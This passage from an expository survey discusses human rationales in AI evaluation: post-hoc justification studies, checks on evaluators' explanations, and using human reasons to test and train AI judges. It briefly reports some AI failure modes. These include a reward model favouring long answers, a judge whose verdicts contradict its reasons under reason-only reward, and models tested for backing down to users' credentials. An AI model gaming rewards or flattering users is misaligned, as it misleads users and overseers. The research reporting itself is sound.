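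In the first test, 128 people watched videos of five moves and rated the reasons that accompanied them. They rated the network's reasons well above reasons picked at random from the recordings, but below the human explanations the researchers considered best. One of the statements they rated was "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." But human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no machine decision to understand.

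Another 65 people compared the two versions. The whole-board reasons gave 48 of them more confidence in the frog's ability, while 15 favoured the other version. Some credited the frog with planning ahead when they read the whole-board reasons and called it short-sighted when they read the others. The moves were the same, so the wording alone had changed how well they thought the frog played.

Ehsan and colleagues write that such rationales "don't literally expose the inner workings of an intelligent system" and recommend them for quick, accessible communication. An evaluator who answers "Why did the system do this?" is in much the same position as the network. They can give the kind of reason people usually give for such actions. People in choice blindness experiments similarly give reasons for choices they never made.

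### Predicting what the system will do next

Asking people to predict a system's behaviour is a stricter test of whether they understand it than asking them to justify an output. Someone who knows why a chatbot gave a particular answer should be able to say how the answer will change if the question is changed. Researchers can then ask the chatbot the new question and check the prediction.

Hong and Roth (2026) used this test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* to find out whether a model's explanations help people understand it. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, the answer given by GPT-4 (a 2023 model), and a related follow-up question. The volunteers guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a short reason for the guess. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

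With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose for five of the seven types of follow-up question, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The claim in the paper's abstract that explanations consistently improve accuracy is too strong for the human results.

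The written reasons help explain why the gain was so small. Many volunteers assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer, which works well when the follow-up barely differs from the original question. In the first phase, they were right 82% of the time when the researchers had changed only a word, such as "all" to "some". When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original, they were right 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin.

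The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. Sometimes they distracted people with persuasive details that didn't determine the model's next answer. Hong and Roth give the example of a volunteer who noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

These volunteers gave reasons for their own predictions rather than defending GPT-4's answers, but researchers could use the same test on people who explain an output. Suppose one evaluator thinks the chatbot gave the tenant a 60-day deadline because it mixed up two countries' laws. That evaluator might predict that it will give the correct 30 days if the tenant names her country. Another thinks the chatbot has learned the wrong deadline for that country and predicts that it will still answer 60. Researchers could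 ask the chatbot the new question several times to see which prediction is more accurate.

Researchers should compare such predictions with those of people who saw the same output but didn't explain it, and with always predicting that the answer will stay the same. They should also include questions where the answer changes. If the evaluators who wrote explanations do no better than someone who always predicts the same answer, their explanations aren't evidence that they understand the system, however convincing they sound.

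## Checking the reasons and turning them into data

Researchers who collect thousands of written reasons have to find the ones that are empty, careless or machine-written, then turn the rest into data they can count or compare. Mistakes at either stage can change what the evaluators seem to have meant.

### How one study checked its explanations

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough set of checks. The researchers studied when people think an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as sending emails, has revealed private information. They recruited 599 people online to compare pairs of messages written by agents. Evaluators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant, then chose the better message and explained why. The final dataset contains 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs. Each annotation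 consists of one person's labels, preference and explanation for one pair.

In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need food rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. The first of two messages contains only this information, while the second also includes medical notes, such as measurements of malnourished children. One evaluator preferred the first message and marked the second as a leak. The evaluator's explanation listed the medical details that the second message revealed, so anyone can check it against the two messages.

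The procedure had six steps:

1. Evaluators read the guidelines, did a practice example and then judged six pairs. Nobody could take part twice.
2. They submitted their labels, preference and explanation for a pair without help.
3. They then saw an AI-written summary of the information in each message, which listed differences but didn't say which details were private or relevant. They could revise anything they had submitted.
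4. Before saving, they needed at least 12 words of explanation, and at least six words on each leak or omission they had marked. The software also warned them about likely mistakes, such as preferring the only message they had marked as a leak or finishing in under 90 seconds. They could dismiss these warnings.
5. A language model audited every explanation.
6. The researchers reviewed the work of people whose explanations the model had often flagged. If they agreed that the work was poor, they removed all of that person's annotations.

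The auditing model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and tagged its faults. It used "vacuous" for explanations with nothing specific to the pair, "style_only" for those that discussed only matters such as politeness or layout, and "hallucinated_claim" for those that described something not in the messages or scenario. The model also worked out which message each explanation favoured and compared this with the recorded preference. Mikhailov and colleagues similarly tested whether reasons revealed the preferences behind them. Unlike a filter that keeps only overlapping excerpts, this audit doesn't penalise an evaluator for noticing something everyone else missed.

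The warnings in the fourth step could lead evaluators to change honest answers. An evaluator might sensibly prefer a message with a trivial leak if the other message is useless, then switch after taking the warning to mean that the answer is wrong. Saving each answer from before and after the warning would show how often this happens.

### Agreement after the checks

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
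|---|---|---|
| Which message is better | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| Whether a message leaks | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| Whether a message omits something | 75.8% | 0.120 |

Evaluators agreed about omissions nearly as often as about leaks, but kappa was far lower. They marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something. Two people marking messages at random at that rate would agree 72.4% of the time (0.835² + 0.165²), so the evaluators' 75.8% agreement on omissions is barely better than chance.

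Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to the rarity of omissions. But the figures imply that when one evaluator marked an omission, a second marked one in the same message only about 27% of the time, compared with about 80% for leaks. Evaluators never saw the records that the agent had read, and requiring an explanation couldn't make up for that. As a result, they usually noticed an omission only if the other message included the missing information.

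The researchers also tested whether the annotations helped AI judges. Four models from Google and OpenAI looked for leaks and omissions in new messages written for the same scenarios. When the judges also saw the human annotations of the original pair, average agreement between pairs of judges (kappa) rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

Judges who read the same notes will probably agree more even if the notes are wrong. A better test is their agreement with the researchers' own careful labels, which covered 60 messages. Without annotations, the judges' average kappa with those labels was 0.45 for leaks and 0.29 for omissions. When they saw annotations of the other message in the pair, it rose to 0.54 and 0.37. The annotations seem to have made the judges more accurate, although 60 messages is a small sample.

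It's unclear whether the explanations contributed to this. The researchers gave the judges labels and explanations together and didn't test them with labels alone. They also trained a reward model on preferences and leak labels without explanations, and it was less useful for training agents than a judge given the full annotations. When they trained one small model with the reward model's scores, 26.1% of its messages were free of leaks and omissions, compared with 32.6% when they used the judge's scores. But the reward model wasn't trained on the omission labels and had no access to the annotations for each scenario. A clean test would compare two copies of the same judge, one given only the labels and the other given the labels and explanations.

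### Reasons written by a language model

Requiring reasons does less to discourage careless work now that a language model can write believable ones in seconds. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West reported that crowdworkers were already widely using these models for writing tasks.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tried to keep such reasons out of a study of literary taste. They asked 28 writers from leading American writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers to compare passages written by people and by AI. Readers justified each choice in two or three sentences that referred to the text. The researchers flagged readers whose reasons were generic, off-topic or inconsistent with their choice. They also checked every reason with Pangram, which detects AI-written text, and excluded anyone they concluded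 had written their reasons with AI.

An AI-written reason spoils this kind of study because it reflects a language model's standard for a good justification rather than what the reader noticed. The reader may have let the model make the choice as well. If many readers use the same model, their reasons will resemble one another, and researchers could mistake the similarity for shared taste. The distortion would be even worse in a study of rationale consistency, where an AI judge could score well by matching reasons another AI wrote.

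Checking that reasons are specific doesn't rule out AI-written ones. A language model can easily write a detailed comparison that quotes both outputs and agrees with the recorded preference, so its explanation could do very well in an audit like the one in *PrivacyAlign*.

Detection programs work well on some AI text and hardly at all on other AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested Pangram on the literary passages, which were up to 450 words long. It detected 97% of those written by ordinary chatbots given instructions and examples, but only 3% of those from models the researchers had trained further on a particular author's books. It never labeled a human passage as AI. A reason of two or three sentences gives a detector much less text to analyze.

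Even a low rate of false alarms could exclude many honest people. The readers outside the writing programmes made about 18 comparisons each. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest reasons, and one flag excluded a reader, the chance of losing an honest reader would be 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. It's safer to look more closely at flagged reasons before excluding anyone, especially since some people write their own reasons and use AI only to correct the grammar. Researchers can also tell evaluators in advance whether that is allowed.

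### Coding reasons into themes

The most familiar way to count reasons is to sort them into themes, as Clark and colleagues did when they separated comments about form from comments about content. Researchers usually read a sample first, then write a codebook that lists and defines the themes. Two people then apply the codebook separately to the same rationales. If their agreement on a theme, measured by kappa, is low, the theme's definition probably needs rewriting.

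Three rationales for the original answer to the tenant might produce these codes:

| Rationale | Codes |
|---|---|
| "The deadline is 30 days, not 60." | Accuracy (against) |
| "It hints that she damaged the flat, but writing first is good advice." | Tone (against), usefulness (for) |
| "Clear and polite." | Clarity (for), tone (for) |

Without "for" and "against", the second and third rationales would both count as mentions of tone, which would hide the disagreement between them. Themes also don't show whether a claim is true. An evaluator who wrongly said the deadline was 45 days would get the same accuracy code as the one who knew it was 30, so researchers need to record the result of any fact-check separately.

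Language models can apply a codebook to far more text than people could read. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 55,463 explanations people wrote for their forecasts of world events. They wrote plain-language definitions of 60 patterns, such as using past data or oversimplifying a complex situation. GPT-4o then scored each explanation 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it showed each pattern, at a total cost of about $400. The model found causal reasoning in 77% of explanations and statistical reasoning in 19%.

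These codes depend partly on how researchers ask for them. When GPT-4o scored the patterns one at a time instead of all together, only 59.6% of its scores stayed the same. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that scoring related patterns together helps the model distinguish them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores agreed with GPT-4o's with a kappa of 0.59. But two models can make the same mistake, so people should still code a random sample by hand.

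### Using reasons to adjust a rating

Themes show what people mentioned but not how serious they thought it was. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, used a language model to turn a rough rating and its explanation into a more precise score. Crowdworkers read an article, a question about it and an answer, usually from an AI system. They then rated the answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information, and explained why.

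People often used these labels differently. In one example, five workers disagreed about whether an answer lacked minor or major information, even though several had noticed the same missing passage about sherpas who might not return to work.

To average such labels, researchers usually give each one a fixed number, such as 70 for "missing minor" and 30 for "missing major". Wadhwa and colleagues instead had GPT-4 score each answer using the article, the label, the explanation, any sentences the worker had listed as missing, and a scoring guide. An answer that lacked minor details lost 5 to 30 points out of 100, and one that lacked a major part lost at least 40. Two answers with the same label could therefore get different scores if their explanations differed.

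Suppose the chatbot now gives the tenant the right deadline, and three evaluators judge whether its answer is complete. With invented scores, the method might work like this:

| Label | Explanation | Fixed conversion | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing minor | "It doesn't say that the 30 days start when she returns the keys." | 70 | 70 |
| Missing major | "She needs to know that the 30 days start when she returns the keys." | 30 | 60 |
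| Missing minor | "It could have suggested recorded post." | 70 | 95 |

The first two evaluators noticed the same omission, so their scores move closer together. The third chose the same label as the first, but the omissions they labeled differed in importance, so those two evaluators' scores move apart.

To test the method, three experts used the same guide to score 145 of the workers' judgements. The table shows the average gap, in points, between each method's scores and the experts' average:

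| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All 145 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversion to 70 or 30 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| Average GPT-4 score for each label | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| Separate GPT-4 score for each explanation | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |

The middle row uses one number for each label, about 79 for "missing minor" and 51 for "missing major". This does nearly as well as scoring every explanation separately, so most of the overall improvement came from choosing better numbers for the labels. A researcher who only needs an average for each system could get much of the benefit by rescaling a sample.

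Reading each explanation did help to rank judgements with the same label, which a fixed number for each label can't do. For "missing minor", GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts' average, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 between pairs of experts. For "missing major", GPT-4's correlation was only 0.20, but the experts also disagreed widely, with average gaps of 13 to 22 points between them. Without the scoring guide, GPT-4's correlations for the two labels fell to 0.05 and 0.06.

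Rescaling didn't make the workers agree more. The average rank correlation between two workers was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues regard this as a good result because they didn't want to remove real differences of opinion. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model might follow the guide more closely, but experts would still disagree about what counts as a good score.

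Researchers can write the scoring guide after collecting the explanations, which lets them rescore old data when their priorities change. It also lets them try several guides and keep the one that favours their own system, so they should settle on a guide before they compare systems. People don't always know why they judged an output as they did, so a rescaled score measures how serious their stated reasons are under the guide, and may not be a more precise record of how much they liked the output.

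### Separating errors from disagreement

When two evaluators disagree, one may have misread the output, or both may have defensible views. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart by asking people to review their own and one another's explanations after a break.

Four evaluators with training in linguistics read 500 pairs of statements. They assumed that the first statement was true and decided whether the second was true, false or undetermined. They could choose more than one label but had to explain each choice in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each evaluator saw all the explanations for each pair, without the writers' names, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

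The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. For example, one statement was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. Evaluators had to decide whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5:

| Label | Explanation | Did its author still accept it? | Other evaluators who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
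| True | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." | No | 0 of 3 |
| False | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." | No | 2 of 3 |
| Undetermined | "The maximum cost of newspaper preprints is not given in the context." | Yes | 3 of 3 |

"True" and "false" both counted as errors. Two evaluators accepted the argument for "false", but the person who wrote it had changed their mind, presumably after realising that the highest price can't be inferred from the lowest. A majority vote among the other three would have kept "false".

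Evaluators rejected 11% of the explanations they had written themselves. They had given 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of these (15%) were errors. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the labels whose explanations had been rejected by the evaluators who wrote them. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only the labels whose explanations most of the other evaluators had accepted. This second increase is partly automatic, because discarding labels that other evaluators disagree with leaves less disagreement to measure.

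People still disagreed after withdrawing their own mistakes, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair of statements. The researchers chose pairs on which earlier readers had disagreed, so the 15% isn't an error rate for ordinary data. Some withdrawals may also reflect social pressure. Someone who sees three explanations for a different label may abandon a defensible minority view, even without knowing who wrote them.

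Each evaluator spent about 26 hours on the first round of review and 15 on the second. Researchers could save some of this time by reviewing only the most doubtful labels, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared ways of finding them. They ranked all 878 labels by how likely each was to be an error, then counted the real errors among the top 100. A random order would find about 15. Ranking labels by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them in an earlier study found 35, and ranking them by how few of the four evaluators had chosen them found 42. Using the other evaluators' verdicts on the explanations found 47, and GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46. Reading the explanations therefore found only a few more errors than counting the four evaluators' labels.

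The same method could work on AI outputs. Suppose one evaluator accepts the chatbot's 60-day deadline and another objects that it should be 30. If the first reads the objection, looks up the law and withdraws their own explanation, the disagreement came from an error. If they still disagree about whether the remark about damage is rude, researchers should probably report both views. Unlike the statements in *VariErr NLI*, a legal answer doesn't contain everything needed to check it, so reviewers would need access to the law.

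Some differences between evaluators persist across a whole dataset. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used the *VariErr NLI* data to test whether software could tell which of the four people had written an explanation. They represented each label and explanation as a list of numbers, e, and did the same for the pair of statements, q. They then removed the part of e that merely reflected the subject matter:

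e − (e·q)q,

where e and q both have length 1. From what was left of a single explanation, the software identified the author about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. When it averaged 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

One evaluator, for instance, chose "undetermined" unusually often, and another wrote the longest explanations. Such habits are hard to see in a single explanation, but they can affect the results of a study with few evaluators. If one of four people mentions tone in nearly every explanation, tone will look like a common concern. Researchers should therefore report how many people raised each theme as well as how many times it came up, and compare systems using ratings from the same people. Removing names from a published dataset also may not hide who wrote what, because these habits can link one person's explanations together.

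### Grading the quality of reasons

Grading each rationale for quality can show which ratings to trust only if good reasons go with accurate judgements. This is hard to test when nobody knows the right answer. Forecasts allow a test because they can eventually be checked against what happened.

Karvetski and colleagues compared human grades for forecasters' explanations with the forecasts' accuracy. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), then compared this with the score of the median recent forecast. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the median forecast was 60%, its score is 0.16, so the forecaster did better by 0.12.

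The graders were forecasters who had worked on the same questions. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for usefulness, guided by a checklist of good forecasting habits. Even so, the average kappa between two graders was only 0.24. The researchers averaged the grades for each of 5,190 explanations and compared them with a score based on the patterns that GPT-4o had looked for. They then repeated the comparison in a second study with different forecasters and questions, where graders rated how helpful each explanation was. The table shows the correlations with accuracy:

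| | Human grades | AI-scored patterns |
|---|---|---|
| First study, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| First study, forecasters' averages | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second study, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Second study, forecasters' averages | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Human grades were almost useless for judging single forecasts in the first study but slightly better than the AI scores in the second. Both measures did much better when averaged over many explanations by the same person, partly because luck matters less over many forecasts. The averaged AI scores did better than the averaged human grades in both studies, although the difference in the first, which covered only 141 forecasters, could be chance.

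The first comparison was also unfair to the human graders. They saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the forecast and could check whether the two matched, which was one of the most informative patterns. The researchers also weighted each pattern using the results of earlier forecasts, but the human grades were not adjusted in this way.

Still, the graders in the first study rewarded the wrong things. Their grades had a correlation of 0.62 with length, measured as the square root of the word count, but length had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). They barely penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a poor forecast once the researchers accounted for the other patterns. Evaluators of AI outputs who expect a grade for their reasons might learn to write more and sound more certain without judging any better.

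Researchers can avoid some of this by grading narrower qualities, such as whether a rationale's claims are true and whether they support the rating. They can test any grading method by giving evaluators outputs with known faults and checking whether those with high grades find more of the faults. In the forecasting data, both the human grades and the AI scores were better at identifying the worst forecasts than at identifying the best. A low grade is therefore a reasonable cue to recheck a rating, but a high grade is weak grounds for giving an evaluator's rating more weight.

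## Using human reasons to test and train AI judges

An AI judge can reach the same verdicts as people without detecting the same faults. A pairwise preference has only two possible outcomes, or three with ties, so a judge can arrive at the right one in many ways. Suppose one chatbot tells the tenant that the legal deadline is 60 days, and another gives a longer answer with the correct 30 days. A judge that favours long answers will choose the second, as people do. If the 60-day answer were longer, the judge would choose that one instead.

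In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found this weakness in a reward model they had trained on people's preferences. They tested it on RM-Bench, which includes short and long versions of good and bad answers. When both answers were short, the model scored the good one higher 84.6% of the time. When the bad answer was the long version, this fell to 59.8%. Training a chatbot on such scores could make its answers longer instead of better.

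That reward model outputs only a number, but many AI judges can also list their reasons, which researchers can compare with people's.

### Matching two lists of reasons

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba introduced rationale consistency in February 2026. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the team and its university collaborators measured it in four steps:

1. They took 1,000 pairs of AI answers from HelpSteer3, a quarter each from general conversation, coding, science and languages other than English, along with the evaluators' written comments.
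2. GPT-5 turned the comments on each pair into a single list of atomic reasons. It merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks, praise and points on which the evaluators contradicted each other. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven reasons, and the average was 4.4.
3. The AI judge listed five reasons in order of importance, then gave its verdict.
4. A second language model compared the two lists. It scored each match from 0, if the judge missed the point or made it too vaguely, to 1, if the judge made the same point with the same key details.

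Each AI reason can count towards only one human reason. If pair k has n_k human reasons, and S_k is the highest total score that any such one-to-one matching gives, then over N pairs

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / n_k).

Suppose people complained that the answer to the tenant gives the wrong deadline and hints that she damaged the flat. An AI judge gives two reasons: "It says 60 days instead of 30, and it hints that she caused damage," and "The tone is unfriendly." The first reason fully matches both complaints but can count only once. If the second matches the complaint about damage with a score of 0.25, the total is 1.25 out of 2, or about 0.63. The rule stops a judge from covering everything with one broad reason, but this judge would have scored 2 out of 2 if it had put the same two points in separate sentences.

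The researchers checked 93 of the human lists by hand and thought they reflected the original comments faithfully. But the lists include only complaints, so a comment such as "The advice to write to the landlord first is sound" would be left out, even if it was the main reason someone preferred that answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips. They had to include the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. People preferred response B to response A, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini:

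| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Matched | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Matched | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Matched | Missed |
| **Score** | **3/4 = 0.75** | **0/4 = 0** |

o3-mini praised B for its emojis, its clearly labelled options and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. The heading would have been there even if the ads had run over the limit. To find the fault in A, a judge has to count. A's first advertisement has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them.

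### The scores of 19 judges

The researchers tested 19 language models in this way. The best matched only about two-fifths of the human reasons, for a score of about 0.4. o3-mini chose the answer people preferred about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro, though the two reached similar verdicts. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but nobody seems to have published rationale consistency scores for the leading models of late 2026.

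The paper treats scores below 0.4 as a sign that language models aren't yet reliable substitutes for human evaluators. But it doesn't report what score another person would get. Each list can combine the comments of several evaluators, and people often notice different faults, so an additional evaluator might also match fewer than half of the reasons. The longest lists have seven reasons, so even a perfect judge, if limited to giving five, would score at most 0.71 on them.

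Scores were almost identical whether Qwen3 Plus or DeepSeek-R1 matched the reasons (R² = 0.983), though this doesn't show that people would match them in the same way. The ranking of the judges also stayed similar on 207 pairs of creative writing that other evaluators had assessed, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

The paper calls a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". AI safety researchers usually use this term for a model that behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. Nothing in the results suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything, and it may just have checked less carefully.

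The newest related scores come from *PRIMEAPE*, published in November 2026, which tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much of each human rationale followed from the judge's, using software that estimates whether one text implies another, rather than splitting rationales into atomic reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36% and the lowest-scoring judge, Qwen2.5-7B, 23%. GPT-5 came fifth with 31%, although it was among the leaders in rationale consistency. The two studies used different answers and evaluators, so it is hard to say which ranking is more trustworthy. Mikhailov and colleagues didn't check their measure against people's opinions of which reasons matched.

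The researchers checked whether the software could work out people's preferences from their rationales. It was right 81% to 88% of the time in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi and Norwegian, but only 56% of the time in Yoruba, so they left Yoruba out of the comparisons of reasons. Human readers recovered the preference from 99% of a sample of 75 human rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, so most of the errors in those languages probably came from the software and not from unclear writing. Nobody tested human readers in Yoruba, so the cause of the low figure there is unknown.

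### Agreement on scores but not on failures

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) compared people's reasons with an AI judge's by giving both the same list of criteria to choose from. They tested how 24 language models behave under pressure in simulated conversations. In one, a user with a flawed business plan mentions their experience at a start-up accelerator. A model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it backs down because of the user's credentials. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 and marked which pass and fail criteria applied.

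Five people then did the same for each of 50 conversations. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the judge's, and the two were within one point of each other in 84% of conversations. To compare the criteria, Petrova and Burden used a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of the judge's criteria that most people also marked, and R is the share of the criteria marked by most people that the judge also marked. For the pass criteria, P was 0.76 and R was 0.63, so F1 was 0.69. For the fail criteria, F1 was only 0.11.

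Petrova and Burden suggest that the criteria may have been ambiguous, that people and the judge may have interpreted behaviour differently, or that the website may have made the criteria awkward to mark. Only eight of the 50 conversations were clear failures, so a few mismatches could also have lowered F1 a lot. Petrova and Burden don't report how much the five people agreed with one another about the criteria. Until someone repeats the test with more failures, a developer could reasonably use this judge to find bad conversations, but should have a person read them before deciding what to fix.

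A judge's rationale gives little sign that its verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE*, people read judges' rationales without seeing the answers and tried to say which answer each rationale favoured. When the judge disagreed with the human evaluator, 87% of the rationales still led readers to the judge's choice, and only 2% led them to the evaluator's. The rationales clearly supported the verdicts, much like those of the models in Wu's experiment that defended choices they hadn't made.

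Comparing the judge's reasons with the human ones was more informative. The judge's reasons covered 36% to 39% of the human reasoning when the judge and the human agreed on the verdict, and 21% to 23% when they didn't. Some of this gap is inevitable, because people who prefer different answers usually give different reasons.

### Judges that must answer without reasons

Most studies of AI judges ask the judge to write its reasons before its verdict, in the hope that this improves the verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges without asking for reasons. Their test, called SAGE, used six answers to each of 650 questions. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer both times. The six answers came from models of very different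 ability in the easier version of the test, and from a single model in the harder version.

The judges normally gave an explanation before choosing. Most became less consistent when the researchers told them to give only a verdict. The results varied more on the harder version, where inconsistency rose by 52% for Qwen3-30B, one of the weaker models, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or became more so.

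In another experiment, inconsistency also fell, by 16.1%, when the judge wrote its own criteria once for each question and applied them to all 15 pairs of answers. This suggests that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. A judge might consider brevity when one answer rambles, then leave it out of the next comparison.

A judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on this consistency test without being accurate. Feng and colleagues report that consistency and accuracy are closely correlated across 13 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on questions with known answers. They didn't show that removing the reasons makes a given judge less accurate.

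They also argue that human judgements are an unreliable standard because 20 graduate students gave inconsistent verdicts on 33% of the harder pairs, compared with 25% for the best AI judge. However, different students saw the two orders of each pair, so the human figure includes ordinary differences of opinion, while the AI figure shows how often the same judge changed its verdict when the order changed.

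The results in *PRIMEAPE* are a better guide to accuracy, if the human preferences are right. Mikhailov and colleagues scored how well judges agreed with those preferences, giving equal weight to the three possible verdicts (A, B or tie). Asking for rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points when judges assessed all five criteria in one response, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately.

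The small gain came mostly from three weak judges, which improved by an average of 7 points, partly because they more often gave a verdict the software could read. Six of the other nine judges got worse. A developer who wants only verdicts should therefore test a judge with and without reasons before paying for the extra text.

### Training on people's explanations

People's reasons can also improve a judge. Tamber and colleagues did this without training, by showing judges the human annotations of a similar case. Two other teams trained models on human reasons and got opposite results.

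For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read two answers, reproduce the evaluators' written justification and then state which answer was better. They compared it with a copy that learned to output only the verdict. The test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers in four categories:

| Category | Full justifications | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
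| Ordinary conversation | 94.4 | 96.1 |
| Difficult conversation | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Mathematics and coding | 84.9 | 90.9 |
| **Average** | **88.1** | **90.0** |

Training on justifications lowered the average score by 1.9 points, mainly because scores fell in mathematics and coding. It raised the score for difficult conversations, the category most like the training data. The justifications were about everyday requests, so they may have taught the model to look for qualities that don't determine whether a proof or a program is correct.

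The model scored 86.1 with one justification per pair and 88.1 with up to three, so having several people's reasons seems to have helped. But ordinary reward models that output only a score beat both versions, with the best reaching 94.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn better by working out for itself why one answer is better. They also warn that a larger dataset or more structured reasons could change the result.

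*HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later paper from the same company, Nvidia, points out that the right and wrong answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions were often formatted differently. A judge could use the formatting as a clue, so part of the gap in that category may have little to do with judgement.

### Rewarding the same points in different words

The Qwen researchers had their model write reasons in its own words and give a verdict, then rewarded it according to how well both matched the human ones. The model made eight attempts for each pair of answers, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

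The reward for reasons was higher when the matching ones came near the top of the list. If people gave n reasons, it was

(1/n) × Σ P(k),

where the sum covers the positions k of the matched reasons, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the first and third of the model's reasons match. The reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. The researchers multiplied this by 1 if the verdict was right and by 0 if it was wrong, so good reasons earned nothing without the right verdict.

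When they rewarded the reasons alone, the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They compared the combined reward with one that depended only on the verdict, and kept the rest of the training the same:

| Model | Test | Verdict rewarded | Reasons and verdict rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
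| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The gains on JudgeBench are the most persuasive, because JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A judge can't do well on this benchmark just by imitating the way people write reasons.

The researchers then used the two versions of the larger judge to train a chat model. On creative writing tasks, the chat model scored 69.1 when trained with the judge that had learned from reasons and 62.0 when trained with the other. On a set of difficult prompts, the scores were closer, at 21.2 and 19.1, and their margins of error overlapped.

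Rewarding only the verdict made the judge's reasons less like people's. On answers from HelpSteer3, the dataset the researchers also used for training, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21, whereas it rose to 0.37 with the combined reward. On creative writing, it fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with the verdict-only reward and rose only to 0.25 with the combined reward. Since most of the improvement didn't carry over to creative writing, the judge may partly have learned what HelpSteer3's evaluators tend to complain about.

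Training also changed the type of reasons the judge gave. Before training, about 18% of them praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Training that rewarded only the verdict raised this share to 62%, while training with the combined reward lowered it to 0.05%. The researchers see the fall as a move towards real comparison. But they had removed praise from the human lists, so praise could rarely earn a reward, and the judge may have learned just to write complaints.

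### Why the two results differ

The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* |
|---|---|---|
| How the model used human reasons | Reproduced their wording | Earned a reward for making the same points |
| What it was compared with | A model that wrote only a verdict | A model that wrote reasons but earned a reward only for the verdict |
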